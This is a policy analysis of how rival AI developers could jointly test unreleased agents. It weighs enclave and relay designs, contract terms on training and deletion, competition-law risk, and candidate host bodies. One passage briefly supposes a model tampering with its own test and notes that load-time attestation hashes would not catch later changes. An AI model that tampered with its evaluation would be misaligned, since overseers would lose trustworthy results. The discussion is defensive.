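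The third layout gives each agent its own enclave and puts a small relay between them in another enclave. C's code never runs on the machine that holds B's weights. Before the trial starts, the relay and each agent's enclave check each other's attestations. When B's agent writes a message, B's enclave encrypts it for the relay, which checks its length, holds it until the next fixed delivery time and encrypts it for C's enclave. At the end of a run, the relay scores the outcome, for instance by checking whether both agents recorded the same price and delivery date. It releases the scores and an agreed number of transcripts, and deletes everything else.

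Parts of this already exist. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype that encrypts messages all the way from a user's computer to a model in a GPU enclave. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes running an open-source language model inside an enclave as an auditor. A relay could use such a model to grade tasks that have no simple check. But the model judges in the government institutes' exercise disagreed with human annotators in at least 15% of cases, so the relay would still have to release some transcripts for people to read.

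In this table, "agreed results" means the scores and the transcripts that everyone has agreed to release.

| | Developers serve their own agents | Both agents share one enclave | Separate enclaves with an attested relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer sees | Its own agent's full record, the rival agent's messages and the host's tasks | Agreed results | Agreed results |
| Each agent sees | Its partner's messages and the task | Its partner's messages and the task | Its partner's messages and the task |
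| The host sees | Its own tasks and all messages | Its own tasks and agreed results | Its own tasks and agreed results |
| The host's cloud company sees | All messages, if the host uses an ordinary rented machine | The amount and timing of encrypted traffic | The amount and timing of encrypted traffic |
| If C's code leaks, C gets | Nothing new | B's messages, the host's tasks and possibly B's weights | B's messages and the host's tasks |

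Both enclave layouts depend on code review. B's developer has to be confident that C's code won't store or send out the messages it receives, and C's developer won't want to show that code to a rival. The approved-list method is meant to solve this problem, but the pilot couldn't fully carry it out. A host could instead review each developer's code in private and vouch for it to the others, but its reviewers would then learn a good deal about how every agent works.

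Reviews would also slow the repairs that make plugfests useful. If B rewrote part of its harness overnight, the host and the three rivals whose messages that code handles would have to approve the new version before testing resumed. B's system instructions could count as private data, like the weights, so B could edit them without a review.

### Tools and outside connections

C's agent still has to read B's messages in every layout. But an enclave can enforce the agreed limit on what C's engineers see, such as ten transcripts per developer, whereas an ordinary host could only promise to respect it.

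The approved list works because the hidden code has no route to a network, but agents also need tools. An agent that buys goods may have to search the web, send email and call a payment service. Information can leave the enclave through each of these connections, and whoever runs the service can read the requests.

The host could put imitation tools inside the enclave, including a fake shop, a fake inbox and saved copies of web pages. The government institutes also used simulated tasks, so such a trial can still be useful, though it is less like real use. Some harnesses also depend on services in their developer's own cloud, such as a search index or a system for running code. The developer would have to move these into the enclave or test a different agent without them.

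Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could also help guard against a model tampering with its own test, because the hashes would no longer match and the machine would stop. But in the procedure they describe, the hashes record the software as it loads, so the enclave would have to keep checking to catch later changes.

### Models too big for one chip

The pilot's model fitted on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. *AViD Workshop 2026* says current enclave technology generally isn't practical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. A two-terabyte model would need at least 25 such chips for its weights alone, and a trial of two such models would need at least 50. Every chip would need attestation, and the links between chips would need encryption. *Attestable Audits* (2025) noted that enclaves then didn't support several GPUs working together. Trask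 and colleagues name large clusters of encrypted chips as their next milestone, so their method didn't yet support them in 2026.

Developers also use different chips. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter article by elsiejang1, reports that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, didn't yet support enclaves, and that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. A developer might therefore have to move its agent to unfamiliar hardware for the trial. Even adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change a GPU's results, and a small change early in a conversation can alter the rest of it. The host could run a few hundred self-play tasks on both kinds of chip to check whether the move had changed the agent's success rate.

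### Physical attacks and the owner of the machine

*Attestable Audits* lists known kinds of attack on enclaves. In a side-channel attack, for example, an attacker works out secrets from clues such as how long an operation takes. In memory aliasing, the attacker makes one piece of memory respond to two addresses, which can get round the chip's protection. When researchers find a flaw like this, the chip maker can issue a fix and users can refuse to send data to unpatched machines, but neither step recovers weights that have already leaked.

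Enclaves generally give limited protection against skilled attackers with physical access to the machine, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, which recommends enclosures that block or at least record tampering. The choice of building therefore matters. B's weights are safest in B's own data centre, because B has no reason to steal them. But B's staff could then open the machine holding C's messages and the host's tasks, which B has a reason to want. A neutral data centre reduces the risk to the messages but increases the risk to the weights. With separate enclaves, each developer could keep its weights in its own building and accept weaker protection for its messages. This seems the better choice, since weights stay valuable for longer.

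The host should run the relay with a cloud company that has no agent in the trial. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists enclave services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which also develop AI models. If Google entered an agent, a relay in its cloud would recreate the pilot's weakness by exposing two or more rivals' secrets to Google. The host should also check attestations directly against the chip maker's certificates.

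A first trial could run only the relay in an enclave. Each developer would serve its agent from its own servers, with its usual chips and tools, and would check the relay's attestation before sending anything. The relay needs little computing power, and its code contains no trade secrets, so the host could publish all of it. The developers could then confirm that the host keeps only the transcripts it agreed to keep. They could still log each other's messages and the host's tasks, which only a contract could forbid.

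## What would the developers sign, and does competition law allow it?

The developers need a contract even if everyone behaves well, because the law protects a secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. But an agreement between rivals about unreleased products can attract the attention of competition authorities.

### What the law protects before anyone signs

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. The information must be valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily discover it by honest means, and the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. A court can order a wrongdoer to stop and to pay for the harm done. If the misuse was wilful and malicious, the court can also award up to twice that sum in additional damages. The European Union's Directive 2016/943 uses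 a very similar definition. Neither law lists the steps an owner must take, so judges look at things like passwords, limits on who has access, and signed NDAs.

If B's developer hands its agent to the host without a contract, it could lose its trade secret rights in the agent. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that disclosing a trade secret to someone with no duty to protect it ends the owner's property right in it. The developer could argue that the circumstances implied such a duty, and courts sometimes accept this, but it would be making that argument after the secret had leaked.

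Without a contract, B might also have no claim if the host questioned B's agent until it revealed its system instructions. The EU directive allows people who lawfully hold a product, and have no legal duty to limit what they learn from it, to study it, take it apart and test it. US law also treats reverse engineering as a proper way to discover a secret.

### Use, training and deletion

Existing contracts between developers and outside evaluators would not work for a joint trial. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from some of them. The assessor may use confidential information, which includes the outputs of unreleased models, only to perform services for OpenAI and may not disclose it to others. Under that wording, a host would need OpenAI's special permission to pass even one message from OpenAI's unreleased agent to a rival's agent.

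A trial agreement therefore needs a permitted-use clause specific to the trial. It should let the host deliver messages to the named partner agent during scheduled runs, score the results, and show each developer an agreed number of failed transcripts. If the clause only limited use to "evaluation purposes", C's product managers could study B's transcripts to plan their own launch and call it evaluation. Anthropic and OpenAI had a similar disagreement in 2025 about what counted as legitimate testing.

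The training ban is meant to prevent distillation, and its definitions matter most. If it forbids only "training on the transcripts", C can ask a model to rewrite them and train on the new text. The clause should also cover training a model to grade answers, writing practice examples based on the transcripts, and giving the transcripts to a contractor who does any of this.

The ban on training should also outlast the duty of confidentiality, which in OpenAI's extracts ends after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret. Once B's agent is on sale, C could argue that the agent's old messages are no longer secret and that C may train on them. A separate promise not to train would still bind C.

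The host can make a breach easier to prove by inventing supplier names for its tasks and using them nowhere else. If C's next model completes one of those names unprompted, C's logs have probably reached that model's training data. The agreement could then let an independent auditor inspect C's training records.

OpenAI's extracts also treat whatever an assessor produces using a non-public model as OpenAI's confidential information. If B and C both had such terms, each could claim the same transcript and stop the host from showing it to the other. It would be simpler for each developer to own what its agent wrote, for the host to own the tasks and scores, and for everyone to use the joint transcript only as the agreement allows.

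A promise to delete the transcripts "when no longer needed" could leave them on the host's machines for years, so the agreement should name a date. The duty to delete must also cover backups and the developers' own logs. OpenAI has given some assessors "zero-data retention", meaning it doesn't store what they send to its models. Every developer in a trial could promise not to store its partner's messages or the host's tasks. The host would still need to keep the scores and the agreed transcripts until any dispute was over.

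### Staff who know two companies' secrets

An engineer at the host who reads both B's and C's system instructions may unintentionally carry an idea from one developer to the other. The agreement can require separate staff for each developer, with only a small scoring team seeing both sides. Only requiring staff to "keep information separate" is weaker, because a person who has seen both sides can't reliably do that.

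Developers may also want to approve the host's staff. OpenAI must approve the people whom Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, sends to work inside the company, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026). OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If four developers could each veto staff without giving a reason, any one of them could remove the host's most critical engineer, so the approval clause should allow vetoes only on those three grounds and require a reason.

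Engineers also change jobs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols for embedded evaluators. A cool-off period normally keeps people away from certain work or employers for a while. Barring them from joining a rival would be hard to enforce, because California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, voids most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can't prevent someone from taking a job, and it can restrict what they do there only on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what they know. If the developers instead agreed among themselves not to hire the host's staff, they could break competition law, since US authorities treat stand-alone no-hire agreements between employers as possible crimes.

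It would be safer for C to promise only that, if it hires a host engineer who has read B's transcripts, it won't assign that person to competing work for six months. C should likewise keep its own engineers who have read B's transcripts from training its next model or setting that model's price.

### What employees may say to the host

If B and C fail together, the host will probably have to ask B's engineers how their harness handles a reply that arrives late. Without clear rules, an engineer might reveal too much, or say nothing for fear of being punished.

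That fear is reasonable. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it hadn't fired them for speaking out. The researchers said they had never received a written explanation of which information they had mishandled, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but a written list of forbidden topics and an approved channel would have made the dispute much easier to settle.

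Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to this. According to the same Hindustan Times article, Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, except for certain categories. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October 2026, lists the exclusions as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

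OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research is more restrictive. OpenAI picks the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo explaining that it can't publish anything based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

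Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI's control over interviews. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. The criticism matters less for a trial, which relies mainly on transcripts and scores, but a developer that chose every interviewee could still keep the host away from an engineer who knew about a fault. The host should be able to ask for an engineer by role, such as the person responsible for the harness, and the developer should promise not to punish anyone for answering questions within the agreed topics.

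### Who pays for a leak?

If the host signs a separate contract with each developer, B has no contract with C. If C then trains on B's messages, it has breached only its contract with the host, which may have lost nothing. B might still sue under trade-secret law, but would have to show that the messages were secret and valuable. All four developers should therefore sign one set of rules, as companies do at plugfests, and agree that each can enforce it against the others.

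The host's liability is harder to set. Suppose, with invented figures, that a nonprofit host receives $500,000 to run a trial and its contract caps damages at that amount. If its staff leaked weights that cost $100 million to train, the developer would recover at most 0.5% of that cost. But no small nonprofit could sensibly sign without a cap, because one mistake could bankrupt it. The agreement could cap the host's liability for honest mistakes at the value of its insurance and leave every party's liability for deliberate misuse uncapped. Even this wouldn't cover the loss of a stolen model, which is another reason not to give the host the weights.

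### Warning the authorities

Suppose the host finds that B's agent will help a stranger break into a power company's computers. In OpenAI's extracts, the exception to confidentiality covers disclosures "required by law or court order", and the assessor must try to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. Under those terms, if no law or court order required a report, the host would need some other right to warn anyone outside B.

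In the US, people aren't liable under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An agent may be dangerous without any law being broken, though, and the immunity doesn't expressly cover claims for breach of contract. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive has a broader exception for people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest.

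The contract can fill the gap by naming the authorities that the host may contact and the kinds of danger that qualify. A weak version requires the developer's consent before the host reports, or makes the host tell the developer first without setting a deadline. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is useful but still internal. A trial agreement could instead give the developer 48 hours to respond before the host contacts an authority, and let the host report at once if people are in immediate danger. The authority receiving the report would have its own secrecy rules.

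### Why talking to a rival can be illegal

Companies compete partly because they don't know what their rivals will do next. If C expects B to launch in June, it may hurry its own agent or cut the price. If C knows that B won't launch until November, it can take its time and keep its price up, so customers can lose even if the companies never agree on anything.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects, but they usually judge an exchange of information by its likely effect on competition. They may also treat the exchange as evidence of a secret agreement. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union can make an exchange illegal even without a formal agreement, and some exchanges are so likely to cause harm that the authorities don't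 have to prove their effects.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors put future prices, production plans and business strategy in this category, along with future product features that matter to consumers. An unreleased agent's test results partly describe its future features, so a developer can't assume that every score is harmless technical data.

A 2021 European Commission cartel case is a good guide to which technical agreements competition law allows between rivals. Engineers from BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust. They agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid, and the Commission found that they had colluded to avoid competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, while Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel.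 But the Commission had no objection to their standardising the filler neck through which drivers add the fluid. For AI developers, agreeing what "deadline" means in a message between agents is like standardising the filler neck, while agreeing how good an agent has to be, or when to launch it, is closer to agreeing on tank sizes.

### Exemptions and missing guidance

The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers partial protection. It covers joint research, including tests on prototypes, and requires courts to weigh a venture's benefits against its harms. If the participants notify the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing, anyone who successfully sues them can recover only actual damages, not the usual triple damages. The government then publishes the participants' names and a general description of the work, which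 would reveal that B had joined a trial but not which agent it had entered. The act doesn't protect exchanges of information about prices, costs, sales or marketing that the research doesn't reasonably need, or agreements that restrict marketing. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight of proposals to slow AI development, also describes the act's protection as partial.

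A 2004 law, the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act, extended similar treatment to bodies that write voluntary standards through an open and balanced process. It does not protect the companies taking part, so a standards body hosting a trial might qualify, but its four entrants would not.

The EU has an exemption for joint research and development, which can include technical testing, but it would fit a trial badly. Competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, and normally all of them must have full access to the final results. A host that shows each developer only the results of its own pairings, to protect the developers' secrets, would break the second condition. The developers would have to rely on the general guidelines instead and show that they exchange no more than the tests require.

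There has been less US guidance on collaborations between competitors since December 2024, when the DOJ and FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on how they judged them. The agencies did so, by a 3–2 vote at the FTC, partly because the guidelines didn't account for technologies such as AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). Comments closed in May, and the agencies had issued no replacement by July, according to the newsletter AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In the autumn the DOJ was reportedly still considering new guidance.

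Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say privately that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason the companies don't cooperate more on security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure what they could lawfully tell each other even about distillation attacks, according to a Bloomberg report that the International Center for Law & Economics cites. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that antitrust risk may deter joint safety testing even when it is clearly beneficial.

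Officials have been less worried. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect big companies from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the DOJ's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, one of his predecessors, said genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects these statements and describes the DOJ's business-review process, in which a company submits a plan and the department states whether it currently intends to challenge it. A host could ask for such a letter before the first trial, although the letter wouldn't stop a private lawsuit.

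The main political argument has been about a different kind of cooperation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow waiver to let developers coordinate on safety, and some lawmakers and smaller companies objected, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. AI companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A trial doesn't require rivals to slow down, so it is much easier to justify.

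A July 2026 bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect companies that share information or assistance for certain AI security purposes. The companies would have to prove in court that they acted in good faith and exclusively for such a purpose, and the bill wouldn't permit them to exchange price or cost information. Even if it became law, it might not help much, because a trial that fixes a misunderstanding between two agents about delivery dates also makes both agents easier to sell. The companies would then find it hard to prove that they acted exclusively for a security purpose.

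### The four developers

In this table, the risk is an estimate from the rules above, since no court has ruled on a trial like this.

| What the developers exchange or agree | Risk | What the host can do |
|---|---|---|
| The B–C score and ten failed transcripts, seen only by B and C | Low | Send them to engineers who don't set prices or launch dates |
| All ten scores, with names, seen by all four before release | Moderate, and higher in the EU | Show each developer only its own pairings |
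| A shared meaning for "deadline" | Low, if it is public and optional | Publish the glossary for anyone to use |
| Launch dates, to help with scheduling | High | Fix the calendar in advance and ask nobody for a date |
| Prices, customers or running costs | High | Use invented prices and leave costs out of the results |
| A promise to delay release until every pair passes | Very high | Report the scores and let each developer decide alone |
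| A joint refusal to admit a fifth developer | High | Apply written entry rules itself |

The competition-law risk can change after the results arrive. Suppose B plans to launch in June and C in October, and the test shows that their agents fail when they work together. Their engineers can discuss who will change the delivery-date field, and B can decide on its own to delay. But if managers from both companies hold a call and then both companies move their launches to November, it will look like an agreement to keep products off the market.

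Private plaintiffs are already making that kind of claim. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. It is only an allegation, but it is a good reason for the host to keep minutes of every joint meeting and have a lawyer present.

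Competitors can break the law by exchanging information even if they do it through a go-between. In US cases about pricing software, two federal appeals courts have focused on whether the software pools competitors' non-public information, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). The UK's competition authority is investigating hotel chains over information they may have shared through a common data provider. The DOJ has filed statements in two lawsuits involving a third-party benchmarking service, one of them about the turkey industry, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

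The key issue is what the host discloses. The rivals have exchanged nothing if the host knows all four launch dates and tells nobody, but if it tells C that May is impossible because another entrant is about to launch, it has passed on the most sensitive fact it holds.

Averages are safer to share than individual scores, but four companies are too few for an average to conceal each one's score. A US safe harbour for surveys of prices and wages in health care, which the agencies withdrew in 2023, required data at least three months old from at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25%. It covered a different kind of information and no longer applies, but an average from four developers would not have met its five-provider minimum.

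The agreement should also cover accidental disclosures. In the EU, a company that receives a rival's plans and stays in the market is presumed to use them unless it objects. If B's launch date reaches C in a badly edited transcript, C should tell the host in writing, delete the file and keep the date from its managers. The agents could also disclose this kind of information during a test if B's system instructions contain a real price list and C's agent asks for a discount. Each developer should therefore remove real prices, customer names and launch plans before entering.

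## Could a standards body or industry consortium host the trials?

Rival companies already run some organisations together, mostly to write technical standards or test products. One of these consortia could host a trial without starting from nothing, because its members have already signed common rules and are used to meeting with a lawyer present. But the companies in the trial would probably also run the consortium.

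### How a consortium works

Companies join a consortium by signing a membership agreement and paying dues. A board controls the money, and committees of members' engineers do the technical work. A recent example is the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which maintains shared software and protocols for AI agents. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced it in December 2025 with software from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

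A member's influence in the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) depends heavily on what it pays. The foundation's *Members* page lists membership prices for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Tier | Dues | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight members, now full) | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat each, and full voting rights |
| Gold | $200,000 | Elects a representative to a shared board seat |
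| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | Joins working groups and can nominate people for committees |
| Associate (nonprofits, universities and government bodies) | Free | No vote |

The AAIF is a "directed fund" of the Linux Foundation, according to CDO Magazine. Under the 2021 charter of LF Edge, another such fund, the board raises and spends the money, while each software project has its own rules. Under the Linux Foundation's agreement for a third fund, the Confidential Computing Consortium, the board needs the foundation's approval to change the charter. If the AAIF has a similar clause, its members couldn't rewrite confidentiality rules in the charter on their own after a bad trial result.

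Consortia also need patent rules. Suppose B's engineer proposes a format for delivery dates, everyone adopts it, and B then demands royalties for its patent on the format. ETSI, which runs the Plugtests, expects members to declare patents that anyone following a standard would have to use, and asks the owners to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Many open-source projects instead use software licences under which contributors also license their relevant patents. The host of a trial would need one of these rules for its shared glossary.

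Rivals accept a standards body or consortium as neutral because no single company owns it and its rules are set before any dispute arises. In January 2026, six months after Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, the AAIF launched MCP Apps, which the two companies had developed together. MCP Apps is a common way for tools to show forms and dashboards inside a chatbot. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026) credits the AAIF's neutral governance for the collaboration. Nalley chairs the AAIF's board, so he has a stake in that claim, but ChatGPT and Claude did both adopt MCP Apps. However, the work didn't require either company to show the other an unreleased model.

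### The Agentic AI Foundation

The AAIF works on the subject closest to a cross-developer trial. By 22 October 2026 it had 305 members, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), and hosted ten projects. One is Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents from different companies can use to pass tasks to each other. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) explains that an agent publishes an "agent card" with its abilities and contact details, which another agent reads before delegating work. Before A2A, engineers had to write new connecting code for every pair of agent frameworks.

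A trial could use A2A as its common message format, but the host would have to keep the agents' cards private, because an unreleased agent's card would reveal its abilities. In October, the AAIF announced that it had also taken on OpenSandbox, software from Alibaba for running agents in isolation and evaluating them (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). These projects supply some of the tools for a trial, but there appears to be no public record of the AAIF testing members' agents against each other or receiving an unreleased model.

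Its committees would also have to work differently. The AAIF records its Technical Committee's meetings and lets anyone watch. That openness is a good reason to trust it with a public protocol, but a trial needs closed meetings, and only a few people should know which agents are in it.

### MLCommons

MLCommons has much more experience of testing competitors' products. Its MLPerf benchmarks measure how fast computer systems train or run AI models. Companies run the benchmarks on their own equipment and submit the results, which other entrants help to review. In the September 2022 round, 21 organisations submitted 5,300 performance results (Russell, 2022, *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference; Intel’s Sapphire Rapids Makes an Appearance*). Intel entered a system using its Sapphire Rapids processor in the "preview" category, for products not yet generally available.

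MLCommons has handled entries from unreleased hardware. Intel let it publish the result, though, whereas an agent's developer would usually want to hide that the product exists. MLCommons appears to have no public record of receiving an unreleased AI model. It supplied the safety prompts for Google's double-blind pilot, but that pilot used a model already on sale. The MLPerf Training round it published in June 2026 still tested whole computer systems.

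MLCommons's review rules are more useful to a host than its benchmarks. According to a 2024 version of the MLPerf rules, the review committee's deliberations and votes are confidential to its members and that round's entrants. MLCommons deletes the private submission repository once the next relevant round becomes public or is abandoned. A trial shouldn't copy either rule exactly. Under the first, developers A and D would hear B's and C's engineers explain why their agents had failed. Under the second, if the next round were delayed by a year, the transcripts would stay on the server for another year.

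### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has the right members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes guidance, funds safety research and helps members share information, but it doesn't appear to have tested members' models or received an unreleased one.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in advanced models, threats to them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It doesn't appear to have published the text. If a trial exposed a security fault in B's agent, this channel could carry a warning to other developers whose agents might have the same fault, after B had time to fix its own. The agreement probably wouldn't cover an ordinary misunderstanding about the word "deadline".

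The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member companies use outside assessors. It separates three functions:

- **Confirmation** checks the developer's own work. The assessor might rerun a test, ask whether it measures what the developer claims, or examine the reasoning from the results to a safety conclusion.
- **Robustness** uses different methods from the developer's. The assessor might apply its own tests or try to break the model's safeguards.
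- **Supplementation** gives the developer expertise or staff that it lacks, such as biologists to help design a test.

A cross-developer trial doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. B has no results with C's agent for anyone to confirm. The trial resembles supplementation because B can't obtain C's agent by itself, but it also resembles robustness testing if the host chooses the tasks. The label could affect who controls the trial. In robustness testing, methods are developed and selected "at the discretion of the assessor", whereas supplementation produces tests for the developer's internal use. Developers that called a trial supplementation could more easily justify choosing the tasks and keeping the results.

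The Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. Assessors should sign confidentiality agreements, control who can see the material, and show that they can handle secrets before they receive any. The Forum admits that secrecy may prevent an assessor from repeating a test exactly if the method reveals a company's sensitive techniques.

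It doesn't define the minimum, which would cause trouble in a joint test. To score B's agent with C's, the host needs only a working connection to each. To find out why they failed, it may need the harness logs from both. If B hands over its logs and C decides that a connection is enough, the host can see only B's side of the failure.

The Forum also leaves most other decisions to each developer, including whether and when to use an assessor and how deep the assessment should go. Its document describes "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards" and allows a company's own staff to do open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the team that did the original tests. It lists accreditation of assessors, sustainable funding and protocols for sharing findings as unfinished work. A host could use the document as a checklist, but four developers could all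 follow it and still disagree about the important terms of a trial.

### ETSI

ETSI's members include equipment makers, network operators, governments and universities, and it works mainly on telecoms and related technology. Its Plugtests give it the most relevant practical experience, but there appears to be no public record of an unreleased AI model being tested at one. ETSI also has a technical committee on the security of AI, so it would have some familiarity with agents, but it would probably have to hire people who know how to run and score them.

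| Body | What it has tested | Confidential entries | Unreleased AI model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation | No known tests of members' agents | No known procedure; its Technical Committee meets in public | No public record |
| MLCommons | Speed of AI systems; safety of AI models | Private repository and confidential review | No public record; it has accepted unreleased hardware |
| Frontier Model Forum | No known tests of its own | Members share some risk information under an agreement | No public record |
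| ETSI | Whether vendors' products work together | NDAs and restricted results | No public record; it accepts unreleased equipment |

### What a consortium would save

A consortium could add a trial to an existing agreement, while a new host would need months to negotiate one with each developer. The consortium would still need the special terms on training, logging and deletion, but it wouldn't have to renegotiate who sits on the board or how members resolve disputes.

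It could also spread the cost. At the listed price, the AAIF's eight Platinum members pay $2.8 million in total, so the hypothetical $500,000 trial would take less than a fifth of that. But Bloomberg and Cloudflare are also Platinum members, according to DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*. If their money helped pay for testing other companies' agents, they might reasonably expect to see the results. The AAIF already offers Gold members early access to its "conformance programs", which check products against a specification. It would have to exclude trials from that kind of benefit, since every extra reader makes a leak more likely.

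Access to engineers may be more useful than the money. When B and C fail together, somebody has to find the person at each company who can explain the failure. Some of those people may already know each other from the AAIF's working groups on "agentic commerce" and "accuracy and reliability". Engineers who have spent a year working on a protocol together will probably agree on the meaning of "deadline" faster than two legal departments would.

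### When the entrants govern the tester

Five of the AAIF's eight Platinum members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) develop AI models. Each Platinum member has one representative on the Technical Committee, so if each has one vote, these five have a majority. The committee reviews proposals for new projects, so it could shape a trial before it began.

MLPerf's rules openly let members vote on matters that affect their own company's entries, as a practical response to having competitors on the committee. This is tolerable when 20 companies vote, because each has only 5% of the votes. In the four-developer trial, every cross-play failure involves two of the four. If B and C want to throw out their score of 31, A and D can at best tie the vote. If B and C have to abstain, the decision is left to A and D, who gain when their rivals look bad. Neither rule works with so few entrants,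 so somebody outside the four has to decide.

Large members can also influence a trial by choosing what it covers. Suppose a committee starts with 40 possible tasks and lets each developer strike out five. B doesn't yet know that its agent fails with C's, so it can't deliberately remove the tasks that would reveal this, but it can remove those on which its agent already does badly. If the other three developers do the same, the remaining 20 tasks may be the easiest. This can happen without collusion, because a committee that works by consensus tends to drop whatever a member objects to.

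ETSI has had a similar dispute over standards. In 2022 the European Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes there than the bodies representing whole groups of interested parties. The EU then changed the law so that only national standards bodies take the key decisions on standards the Commission requests.

### Newcomers and foreign companies

A start-up with fewer than 100 employees can join the AAIF for $10,000 even if it doesn't yet belong to the Linux Foundation, but it can't buy a guaranteed board seat because the Platinum tier is full. Foreign companies can join too, including Chinese ones, but all eight Platinum members are American. Huawei joined as a Gold member in early 2026 and Alibaba in August, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026).

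Alibaba's membership shows how awkward open admission could become. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of the largest of the distillation campaigns against Claude described earlier. If the AAIF hosted a trial open to all members, Anthropic might have to let an Alibaba agent read messages from its next model, and would probably stay away. But if the American members voted to keep Alibaba out, their joint refusal would risk scrutiny under competition law. The host could require every entrant to pass the same security inspection and let each developer refuse a particular partner on its own, as HbbTV does, though some pairings would go untested.

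The Frontier Model Forum avoids much of this by having few members, all of them large developers. A trial there would be easier to arrange but would leave out most of the companies whose agents the public will encounter.

### Keeping members away from the results

An independent chair is the simplest reform. Nalley works for Amazon Web Services, but the AAIF could appoint someone from outside its membership to chair a trial committee. The chair could stop members from suppressing an item, but five developers on a committee of eight would still outvote everyone else.

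Reserving seats for other groups would change the votes. AgenticAdvertising.org, which promotes a protocol for agents that buy and sell advertising, has ten board seats each for marketers, publishers, agencies and technology companies, but the seats are hard to fill. Marketing Brew's *Agentic advertising trade group debuts board amid broader industry adoption* reports that 22 of the 40 seats had members, 20 of them from publishers and technology companies. A trial committee could reserve half its seats for retailers, insurers and consumer groups, but it might have to pay smaller organisations to attend, and it should not vote until the seats are full.

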